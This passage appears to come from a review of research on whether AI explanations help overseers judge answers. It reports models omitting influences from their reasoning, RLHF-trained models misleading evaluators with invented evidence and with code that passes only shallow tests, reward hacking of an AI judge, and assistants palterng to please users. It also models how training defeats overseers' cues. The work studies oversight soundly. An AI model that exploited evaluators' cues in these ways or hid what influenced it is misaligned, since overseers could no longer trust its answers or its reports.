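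Explanations seem to help AI judges more than they help people. In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker AI judge by about 30 points on average and that of a stronger one by about 15. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers help other models predict their behaviour, and that for the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of wrong predictions. The explanations therefore contain information about the model, even if people make little use of it.

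Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied faithfulness directly in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They showed 200 people wiggly curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere hid that stretch, so people needed a highlight to find it. The highlight covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch, depending on the group. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's classification of 20 more.

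| Overlap with the right stretch | Accuracy in predicting the AI |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would score 50%, so explanations that were 70% faithful were almost useless. Participants who saw them didn't seem to realise this. Of that group, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with perfect highlights.

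This is good evidence that faithfulness can matter for predicting a system, but it also gives some support to the view that only results matter. With perfect highlights, 23 participants predicted at least 80% of the classifications correctly, but only 12 of them could name the rule. The other 11 may have learned to use the highlights without understanding the AI, or may have been unable to put what they had learned into words. The simulated AI was also always right, so highlights that were faithful to it were just as informative about the true class, and the experiment can't show whether people need the faithfulness or the information about the true class.

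*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, instead of as accounts of its reasoning. A model could, for example, present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Yet the paper also says that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". These positions are hard to reconcile when a sound argument settles the question, because people could then safely act on the argument even if it didn't reflect the model's reasoning. They are easier to reconcile on open questions, where an argument can mislead through its choice of points even if every point is true.

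### How often models report what influenced them

Recent tests show that reasoning text often omits such influences. Across Young's 12 models, the reasoning acknowledged a planted hint in 69.7% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% when it was a statement that the model had previously chosen that answer. The rates also depend on the scoring method, and a different classifier put the overall rate at 82.6%.

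An overseer who sees only the final answer learns much less. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the visible answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. Reading both is still not always enough. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a related analysis, found no acknowledgement in either place in 11.8% of cases.

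Whether a model mentions a hint is an imperfect measure of whether its reasoning is faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that a model may mention a hint while comparing answers at the end, even if the hint had no influence.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 models information about a user's views and counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those views. In one scenario, the question was how to vote on resettling Afghan refugees. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool, such as one that retrieves emails, than when the same text was in the user's message. They also recorded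 it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material than when they were given a summary.

Gema and colleagues then had another AI model look for tailored answers. Showing this monitor the reasoning as well as the answer improved its discrimination score by only one or two points when the information was in the user's message, and did not clearly improve it when the information came from a tool. A reader who checked every claim in a tailored answer might find nothing false and still not learn that the model had picked the side the user already favoured.

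### When training changes what explanations indicate

The main objection to judging explanations by results is that the results may not last. Training can adapt a model's explanations to what overseers approve, unlike the symptoms of a disease, which don't adapt to what doctors find reassuring. Guo's framework calculates every value from a fixed joint distribution of cases, explanations and true states, estimated from data with known answers. Guo and colleagues offer a method for when the right way to score decisions is uncertain, but a change in the distribution would require a new estimate.

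In the invented example, suppose overseers approve confident explanations and training makes every explanation sound confident, while the model still gets 70 questions right. The independent value falls from 8 points to zero, and someone who makes the best possible use of tone gets 70 verdicts right instead of 78. The theoretical value remains 25 points, because an ideal agent could still work through the questions. A person who checks the reasoning is better protected, but training could also favour explanations with fewer checkable claims.

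Training can weaken faithfulness too. Young cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, while their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Penalizing what models write in their reasoning may also weaken faithfulness.

Defenders of the view can reply that developers should measure the explanation's value again after each round of training. That works for questions with known answers, but explanations would be most useful on the hardest questions, where nobody knows the answers needed to measure their value. Developers would have to assume that explanations relate to the truth in the same way on those questions as on the ones they can score, and an overseer who relies on cues couldn't tell if that assumption were wrong.

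## Do explanations help overseers tell right answers from wrong ones?

The positions first disagree about whether explanations improve d', a measure of how well overseers tell right answers from wrong ones. Checking should raise d', while deference should only lower c, the bar for accepting an answer. Cue reading could produce either result. Students who judged LSAT answers with a model's explanations seem to have discriminated better than those who saw only the answers, but the experiment included only four wrong answers. Experiments with a wider range of mistakes have had mixed results, and some of their figures support a different conclusion from the one the researchers drew.

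### Exam problems that participants couldn't solve

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati chose questions that participants were unlikely to answer correctly alone, so that any improvement would have to come from the explanations. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Each participant judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a base payment plus 25 cents for each correct verdict.

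Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers, one also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and one saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, which a second model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was correct. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

Palod and colleagues report accuracy, recall (the share of right answers that participants accepted) and precision (the share of accepted answers that were right). The table's other columns follow from these. For example, people who saw traces accepted 76 of every 100 right answers, and 57.9% of the answers they accepted were right, so they must have accepted about 55 of every 100 wrong answers.

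| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.3% | 60.4% | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.0% | 56.2% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.5% | 58.3% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

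Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures for traces don't fit this conclusion well. Discrimination (d') was about 0.57 with traces, slightly higher than with two-sided explanations and three times as high as with the answer only. People who saw traces accepted 76% of the right answers, 15 points more than the answer-only group, but accepted only about two points more of the wrong ones. If they had discriminated no better than the answer-only group, they would have accepted about 70% of the wrong answers at that rate of accepting right ones.

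Traces also made people readier to accept answers, as measured by c, while two-sided explanations left c unchanged. As a result, the two groups reached the same accuracy but made different mistakes. For every 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people with traces accepted about eight more of each than people with two-sided explanations did. If accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake, an overseer would do better with two-sided explanations. Palod and colleagues therefore have a good case for preferring them, even though the evidence doesn't show that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones better than traces do.

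The sample is too small to be sure that any of the explanations raised d'. Even if we treat all the judgments as independent, the margin of error is about 0.36 for each d' and about 0.5 for the difference between two groups. The gap of 0.38 between traces and answers alone could therefore be due to chance.

The paper's tests compare each group with the people who saw two-sided explanations. The odds of a correct verdict were almost identical with traces (odds ratio 1.01, p = 0.93) and lower with the answer only (0.72, p = 0.03). Palod and colleagues don't report a test of traces against the answer only, which would bear most directly on their claim. The answer-only result depends on their statistical model, which allows for differences between participants and between problems. A simple comparison of 116 correct verdicts out of 192 with two-sided explanations and 102 out of 192 with the answer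 only gives a p-value of about 0.15. When the AI was wrong, only the one-sided explanations led people to accept significantly more answers than the two-sided ones did.

### When a trace seems helpful

After each verdict, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct the verdicts of the people who saw traces.

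| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trace seemed helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Trace didn't seem helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

People accepted nearly every answer when the trace seemed helpful, and told right answers from wrong ones mainly when it did not. In the lens model's terms, seeming helpful had a utilisation of about 0.53 and a validity of about 0.11. Hartwig and Bond found a similar imbalance for many cues to lying.

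This pattern looks like reliance on a weak cue, but checking the trace could also produce part of it. Someone who finds a false step in a trace will probably reject the answer and call the trace unhelpful. People also rated helpfulness after giving their verdict, so some may have chosen a rating to match it.

The study can't separate these possibilities because it did not vary the soundness of the traces independently of their style. R1's traces contain many expressions of doubt. The paper's example reaches a right answer, but it still includes a check on whether the property used is "always valid" and a second derivation of that property. If R1 expresses more doubt on problems it gets wrong, readers could tell right answers from wrong ones by how hesitant the trace sounds. Discrimination was lower with the summaries, which would have removed much of that hesitation, but they also removed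 steps that a careful reader could have checked.

### Fourteen AI judges

The best-controlled evidence concerns overseers that are AI models. JUPE ("judge under plausible explanation"), a benchmark that Cai and colleagues released in October 2026, keeps the image, question and proposed answer fixed and varies only the accompanying text. Its main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini wrote the proposed answers, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. The AI judges saw the image but no reference answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

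GPT-5.4 mini also wrote plausible explanations of 80 to 100 words, in three kinds. The first was a plain justification, the second was the reasoning the model had produced along with the answer, and the third was that reasoning rewritten with one of 41 persuasion techniques, ranging from logical appeals to flattery and threats. There were two controls, a text with no content and a text belonging to a different question. The table gives averages over the 14 judges, with changes in c and d' relative to the condition with no text.

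| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – | – |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty text | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched reasoning | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

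With plausible explanations, judges rejected wrong answers 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points less often, and the drop for right answers was nearly as large. Their criterion, or threshold for accepting an answer, shifted clearly towards acceptance. The changes in average d', which measures how well judges tell right answers from wrong ones, were small enough to be chance, though their uncertainty ranges run from −0.16 to +0.31, so a modest improvement is still possible. Accuracy fell from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. One judge, Google's Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate with explanations even though it rejected wrong answers 8 to 10 points less often.

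The persuasive arguments worked no better on average than the plain justifications, and the amount of rhetoric a technique added did not correlate with how many more wrong answers the judges accepted. Threats added the most rhetoric and packing in information added the least, yet the two had almost the same effect.

Explanations also changed verdicts that the judges had seemed sure of. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" after seeing a plausible explanation, compared with 10% after seeing the empty text.

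### What the empty and mismatched explanations show

The empty text is a paragraph about examining the image carefully and weighing its "key visual elements". It never mentions the answer or anything specific in the image. It made judges slightly less likely to accept answers, so the mere presence of an explanation can't account for the shift toward accepting answers. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, by contrast, placebo text raised AI judges' confidence, though confidence and acceptance are different measures.

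The mismatched text was reasoning about another question from the same field. For example, a judge might see a question about one chart with an explanation of a different chart. All 14 judges became much less accepting, so they must have processed the explanations well enough to tell whether the text supported the given answer.

But noticing that an explanation fits the answer is different from checking whether the explanation is true. The judges could have checked each plausible explanation against the image, which should often have exposed false claims in the explanations for wrong answers. If they had done this well, d' would have risen. Instead, a fitting explanation made them more likely to accept an answer and a badly fitting one made them less likely to, by about the same amount whether the answer was right or wrong. Fit was a poor cue to whether an answer was right because GPT-5.4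 mini could write a fitting explanation for nearly any answer.

This result also means we can infer less from the puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick. Trouche and colleagues showed that people notice when an argument doesn't fit the question. The judges in JUPE noticed this too, but they were still misled by wrong arguments that did fit the question.

Knowing the right answer only partly protected the judges from persuasive explanations for wrong ones. Cai and colleagues built a second set from easy questions, which the judges answered with 93% accuracy when asked directly, and paired them with deliberately wrong answers. The judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation and about 77% when they saw a persuasive one. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5% of the questions correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by about seven percentage points when it read arguments for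 the wrong answers.

### Two judges that didn't become more accepting

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna caught more wrong answers with plausible explanations than without them, but for different reasons.

Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter whenever any text came with the answer, by about the same amount (0.11 to 0.12) whether the text was a real explanation or empty. It also reacted least to mismatched reasoning. It seems to have judged the answers mostly from the image and made little use of the explanations, so they neither misled it nor helped it.

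The case that explanations help looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Luna. Its d' rose by 0.50 with plain justifications, 0.22 with reasoning and 0.36 with persuasive arguments. But it also rose by 0.29 with the empty text, so a large part of the gain can't have come from the content of the explanations. The improvement also didn't carry over to a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, where Luna, like most of the other judges, accepted more wrong answers when they came with explanations.

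JUPE tested AI judges, and people may not respond the same way. Its evidence is also stronger for weak judges than for strong ones. The eight open-weight models, which have between 2 and 32 billion parameters, rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often when they saw explanations. For four of the six proprietary models, the drop was 4 to 13 points. Cai and colleagues ran the proprietary models at their lowest reasoning settings, and judges allowed to reason longer might check more. But plausible explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when judges were asked to reason before giving a verdict.

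### Persuasive explanations for human overseers

An experiment with people gave a similar result for persuasion. For *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was right 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and instructions. Some saw no explanation, while others read one in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

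Explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, but they led people to follow the AI more often. The increase was clearest for the neutral style and seemed to fade with the extreme one, perhaps because people found its language unconvincing. Plain justifications were likewise enough to sway the AI judges in JUPE.

In an analysis they hadn't planned, Marusich and colleagues separated right predictions from wrong ones and found that much of the increase in reliance was on the wrong ones. This suggests that explanations slightly lowered discrimination. The accuracy results also suggest this. With an AI that is right about 70% of the time, people who follow it more often on right and wrong predictions alike should become more accurate. For accuracy to stay exactly the same, their reliance on wrong predictions has to rise 2.3 times as much as their reliance on right ones. But the accuracy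 evidence is weak, because a five-point rise in reliance on both would have raised accuracy by only two points, which a study of this size could easily miss.

### Chest X-rays

Doctors have relevant training and something to check the explanation against, so we might expect explanations to help them more. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays for which an AI had suggested a finding such as pneumonia. The AI was right 70% of the time. Twenty of the X-rays came with no explanation, 20 with a written explanation, 20 with a heatmap of the regions that had influenced the AI, and 20 with both.

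Across all the images, the type of explanation made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with written explanations than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. They also agreed with the AI more often when it gave only a written explanation (67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% otherwise). Participants liked the written explanations best. They thought they were using four different AI models, and judged the one with heatmaps to be much less accurate than the one with written explanations, though the two were equally accurate.

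Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how much correct information each explanation contained, so the study can test whether participants check explanations against the X-ray. An explanation can accurately describe what is in an X-ray and still support the wrong diagnosis. A participant who checks the description should be more willing to accept the AI's suggestion when the description is accurate, which will help if the suggestion is right and do harm if it is wrong.

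More correct explanations made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This pattern was weaker for written explanations than for heatmaps, so participants seem to have been less sensitive to how correct the text was. When an accurate written explanation supported a wrong suggestion, participants were about ten percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. They may have checked the explanation competently and still been misled, because its description of the X-ray was mostly true.

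Combining text and heatmap worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. In those cases, participants were 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone, and they also did better than with no explanation. One possible reason is that the heatmap let them compare the written claim with a particular place on the image. A heatmap that lands in an implausible place can expose a mistake. In another part of JUPE, however, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object named in the proposed answer, and the share of wrong answers that AI judges caught was about seven points lower than with the written explanation alone. The box marked the named object correctly even when that object was the wrong answer, so it made the answer look well supported without giving any evidence for it.

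Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people had some ability to judge AI advice without explanations. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong, a d' of about 0.43. In a dataset of dermatologists judging possible skin cancers, explanations did not make the doctors more accurate than the AI's advice alone did.

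### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because their tasks differ. A solution to a mathematics or logic problem contains most of what a reader needs to judge it, so a patient reader can find a false step. An explanation of why a student will probably pass a course contains no proof. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the model had only the facts that participants could already see in the table, so they could learn from its explanation how it had weighed those facts, but very little about whether the student had passed.

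Explanations can also fail to help because checking is already easy. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) compared several kinds of explanation in a study where 136 people judged AI answers to questions about a passage of text. The correct answer was always in the passage, so participants could find it by reading. Performance did not differ significantly between explanation types, or between those and two control conditions without explanations. These results fit Fok and Weld's view that an explanation has to make verification possible, and Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that it also has to make verification easier.

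The overseer's knowledge matters for similar reasons. Before seeing each answer in the exam study, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The table shows how accurate their verdicts were.

| What participants saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with more time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
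| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer gained nothing from explanations, and may have done worse with traces and two-sided explanations, although this column has few judgments. People who thought they might solve the problem with more time gained the most. This is what we would expect if explanations help people check answers, because these people knew enough to follow a solution but couldn't quickly produce one. But people who couldn't solve the problem at all also gained, and traces helped them most. They may have followed the reasoning or relied on cues.

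The share of wrong answers matters too. If the AI in the exam study had been right more or less often, the results could have been different even if participants had still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates.

| What participants saw | AI right 20% of the time | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 49% | 54% | 58% |
| Reasoning trace | 51% | 60% | 70% |
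| Two-sided explanation | 56% | 60% | 65% |

Traces and two-sided explanations tied only because half the answers were wrong. Traces would look better with a more reliable AI, and two-sided explanations would look better with a less reliable one, though people might change how readily they accept answers as they learn how reliable the AI is. The same reasoning helps explain why participants who trusted the AI more did worse in the study by Pafla and colleagues. Half of the AI's answers in that study were wrong, so accepting everything would have scored only 50%, and the researchers suggest that doing well required some distrust.

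When researchers make half the answers wrong, it is usually to get enough mistakes to study. The share of wrong answers in everyday use is very different.

An AI that is right 98% of the time makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 answers. An overseer who judged those answers the way the people with traces did would catch about 9 of the mistakes but also reject about 235 of the 980 right answers, or about 26 right answers for each mistake caught. Few overseers would keep checking for long at that rate, and one who accepted every answer would be right 98% of the time.

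## Do the cues survive training against the overseer?

So far, overseers have mostly judged explanations from systems that weren't trained to win their approval. When developers train a system using an overseer's verdicts as the reward, its explanations come to contain more of whatever the overseer favors. Overseers who rely on cues should then become less accurate as training weakens the link between those cues and correctness. Accuracy should hold up fairly well if overseers check the reasoning instead, because a false step remains false however persuasive the explanation is.

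### How much effort goes into the cue

Suppose an overseer scores each answer on its quality, q, and on a cue, k, such as a confident tone:

score = a·q + b·k

The overseer responds to the cue, perhaps without intending to reward it. Producing quality q takes effort q²/(2m), and producing a cue of level k takes effort k²/(2n), so each further increase in either takes more effort than the last. Quality is easier to produce when m is large, and the cue is easier to produce when n is large.

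Training pushes the system towards the values of q and k that give the highest score after costs. A little more quality adds a to the score for each unit and costs q/m, so it is worth adding until q/m = a. The same reasoning applies to the cue, and the best response is

q = a·m and k = b·n

The system therefore puts effort into the cue in proportion to the weight the overseer gives it. Suppose the overseer gives quality a weight of 0.8 and the cue a weight of 0.2. If both are equally easy to produce (m = n = 1), the system produces 0.8 units of quality and 0.2 of the cue. If the cue is five times easier to produce (n = 5), the system produces a full unit of it, more than it produces of quality, even though quality has four times the weight. The score rises from 0.68 to 0.84, but quality stays at 0.8.

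On harder questions, m is smaller. A correct answer is far harder to produce for an open research problem than for an exam question, but writing a confident paragraph takes about the same effort for both. Under this model, cues should therefore make up more of the score on the questions where overseers most need help.

In this version, work on the cue doesn't reduce quality, because it doesn't make improving quality any harder. If both drew on the same limited capacity, quality could fall as well.

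### What happens to cue validity

Training can strengthen a cue without reducing its validity, because validity is the correlation between the cue and correctness. If training makes every explanation more confident by the same amount, the most confident ones are still the most likely to be right. An overseer who keeps the old threshold will accept more correct answers and more incorrect ones, which lowers c but not d'. Validity falls if training strengthens the cue more on some answers than on others for reasons unrelated to correctness, or if the cue reaches a ceiling and every explanation sounds certain.

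A small extension of the model gives the size of the fall. Let the cue start at a natural level k₀, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ with correctness, and let the cost apply only to moving the cue away from that level. Training then moves the cue to k₀ + b·n. If n varies between answers with a standard deviation of s, and is unrelated to k₀ and to correctness, the new validity is

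ρ / √(1 + b²s²)

Validity would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 if b·s were about 2.8, that is, if training added nearly three times as much irrelevant variation as the cue had to begin with.

In the earlier example of the lens model equation, the overseer had Re = 0.6, Rs = 0.9 and G = 0.95, so the cues contributed about 0.51 to accuracy. If Re falls to 0.2 and nothing else changes, they contribute 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.17. With C at 0.3, total accuracy falls from about 0.62 to 0.30. The overseer still applies the same rule just as consistently, and cannot notice the change without knowing which answers are right.

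Keeping G at 0.95 is probably too optimistic. Training optimizes most for the cues the overseer weights most, so those cues are likely to lose the most validity. The overseer's weights would then no longer match the best ones, and G would fall too.

### Cues that wrong answers can't cheaply show

Defenders of cue reading can fairly reply that a cue can stay valid under training if it is hard to produce for a wrong answer. Economists call this costly signalling. A degree, for example, can indicate ability even when everyone knows that employers reward it, if less able students find it much harder to earn.

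In the model, let n be n₁ for right answers and n₀ for wrong ones. Training then widens the gap in the cue between right and wrong answers by b(n₁ − n₀). If the cue is equally easy to produce for both, the gap stays the same. If wrong answers can't have the cue at all, n₀ is zero and rewarding the cue makes it *more* informative. In the maze experiments, for example, every path to a wrong exit crossed a wall, so no amount of training to draw convincing paths could have led a system to draw a valid one to a wrong exit.

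Liao and Sundar's advice to use "expensive" cues therefore needs a qualification. The cue must be harder to produce for wrong answers than for right ones. A long, well-organised explanation takes a human expert work, but a language model can write one for almost any answer with about equal ease.

Consistency is an intermediate case. A true account is consistent without effort, but a system giving a false one has to keep it from contradicting the facts around it. A capable system may do that easily, especially if the overseer sees only a few of those facts.

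### Shared habits make judgments predictable

Training can exploit a cue only if overseers respond to it consistently, because a system can't learn from random mistakes. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, tested how consistent people's mistakes are on a related judgment. In six experiments, 4,600 people read self-descriptions like those in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host pages, and decided whether a person or an AI had written them. In the three main experiments, they were right only 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for accuracy or giving them immediate feedback made no real difference.

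People nevertheless agreed with each other more often than chance, so they must have shared some habits. They were right to suspect AI more often when text was repetitive or nonsensical, since AI was more likely to have written it. But they also suspected AI when they saw grammatical errors, long words or unusual word pairs, all of which were more common in human writing. They took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author, though neither was significantly associated with human or AI authorship. A simple rule based only on repetition and nonsense would have been right 58.8% of the time.

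Jakesch and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict people's verdicts. Although the classifiers were right only about 58% of the time, the researchers could use them to produce AI texts that were more likely to seem human. New participants judged 65.7% of these texts to be human, compared with 51.6% of ordinary AI texts and 51.7% of texts written by people. If accepting a text means judging it human, d' fell from about zero to −0.36, which is worse than guessing, because the new texts suited people's habits of judgment.

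The experiments used early language models, and people judged who wrote a text, not whether an answer was correct. There was also only a single round of optimisation, against a rough prediction of people's judgments. Training a model on an overseer's verdicts repeats this kind of optimisation many thousands of times.

### Training for human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how such training affects human overseers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgments, train a reward model to imitate them, and then train the language model to score well with the reward model. The researchers trained two small models this way, both now old. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs.

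The evaluators were ten students with programming experience and 35 people recruited online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes for each program, and didn't know whether the output came from a model before or after RLHF. For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, a general one based on ordinary users' preferences between chatbots and one based on people's evaluations of similar arguments.

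In all three set-ups, evaluators' approval and error rates both rose after RLHF, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. An extra approval raises the error rate if the output is wrong and lowers it if the output is right. The last two columns show what the published changes would imply if the share of correct outputs had stayed exactly the same.

| Task | Change in approval rate | Change in error rate | Extra wrong outputs approved, per 100 | Extra right outputs approved, per 100 |
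|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | +7.4 points | 8 | 1 |
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | +15.6 points | 11 | −5 |
| Programs | +14.3 points | +14.4 points | 14 | 0 |

Nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. If evaluators had only become more lenient, they would have approved more correct outputs too, so they also became worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. With the task-specific reward, their error rate reached 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

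The result for programs is the most troubling for people who hope that checking will survive training, because these evaluators did check. They could run each program on their own test cases, and in a pilot study they wrote an average of 2.4 simple ones. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. Passing those tests had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness.

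After training, the model wrote more programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed on other inputs. These programs were harder to read and had fewer of the errors people usually look for. Passing a few easy tests had been a reasonable cue to correctness, but wrong programs could pass them too. More thorough tests would have been harder for a wrong program to pass.

On the passages, the trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. This is a reason not to rely on internal consistency once models are trained this way, although inconsistency was one of the better cues in explanations from models without this training. Evaluators had the passage in front of them, so they might have caught the invented evidence with more time, but the experiment can't show how well they would have done without the three-minute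 limit.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading outputs using the model's internal activity. They used a method that had detected deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance here.

### When users reward good news

Training can also target something other than correctness, such as users' satisfaction. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to the truth. The paper studies shopping assistants built on small Llama models, before and after training for users' immediate satisfaction. A user wanted a product with a particular feature. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left the matter open. The table gives results for one of the models.

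| The assistant's information | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not known | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common. Before training, the assistant's information supported about 73% of its claims that the feature was present. Afterwards, it supported only 39%, although users were much more satisfied. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They found that training had mostly not confused the model about the facts, but had made its claims depend less on its beliefs.

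The same data give some support to the costly-signalling reply. When the assistant stated that the feature was *absent*, its information backed the claim in about 75% of cases before training and 79% afterwards. Training made such statements much rarer, because bad news lowers satisfaction, but they were still reliable enough that an overseer could reasonably trust a system more when it admits a problem than when it offers reassurance.

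Training also increased what Liang and colleagues call paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. For example, an assistant might praise an investment fund's past returns and leave out its high risk. Of the four kinds of misleading language they measured, paltering had the strongest association with poor purchasing decisions after training, and that association was nearly twice as strong as before. An overseer who checked every sentence in such an answer would find nothing false, so they would have to look for missing information to catch the paltering.

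This is weaker evidence about overseers who are trying to judge correctness, since satisfaction was the wrong target. Another limitation is that an AI model classified the misleading language, and people given the same task agreed with each other only slightly. The figures in the table don't depend on that classification.

### An AI judge with and without a critic

The most informative recent experiment used an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked whether a second AI that criticises each answer can protect the judge during training. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), the reward comes from an AI judge instead of people.

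The solver was a model of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The judge could solve about 67% of the hard competition-style math problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

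In the baseline, the judge read the solver's written solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. It judged each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of verdicts that called the answer correct. In the other set-up, a critic first read the solution and wrote an objection, and the judge then read both. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's. The same model played solver and critic and learned both roles together.

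Kenton and colleagues tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is the same kind of measure as r in the lens model equation. Without a critic, the correlation declined steadily. The solver's accuracy peaked early and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near a higher peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline. Training on verified answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference between that and the baseline.

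The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain at the peak, because developers without known answers can't tell when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training then. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that the critic's peak was really higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

Slower training may explain part of the lasting accuracy. When training with a critic, the researchers used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Less pressure on the judge at each step would delay hacking even if the critic's objections were useless. A baseline trained equally slowly would help settle this, though slower training alone wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak.

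### What the judge and the critic learned to do

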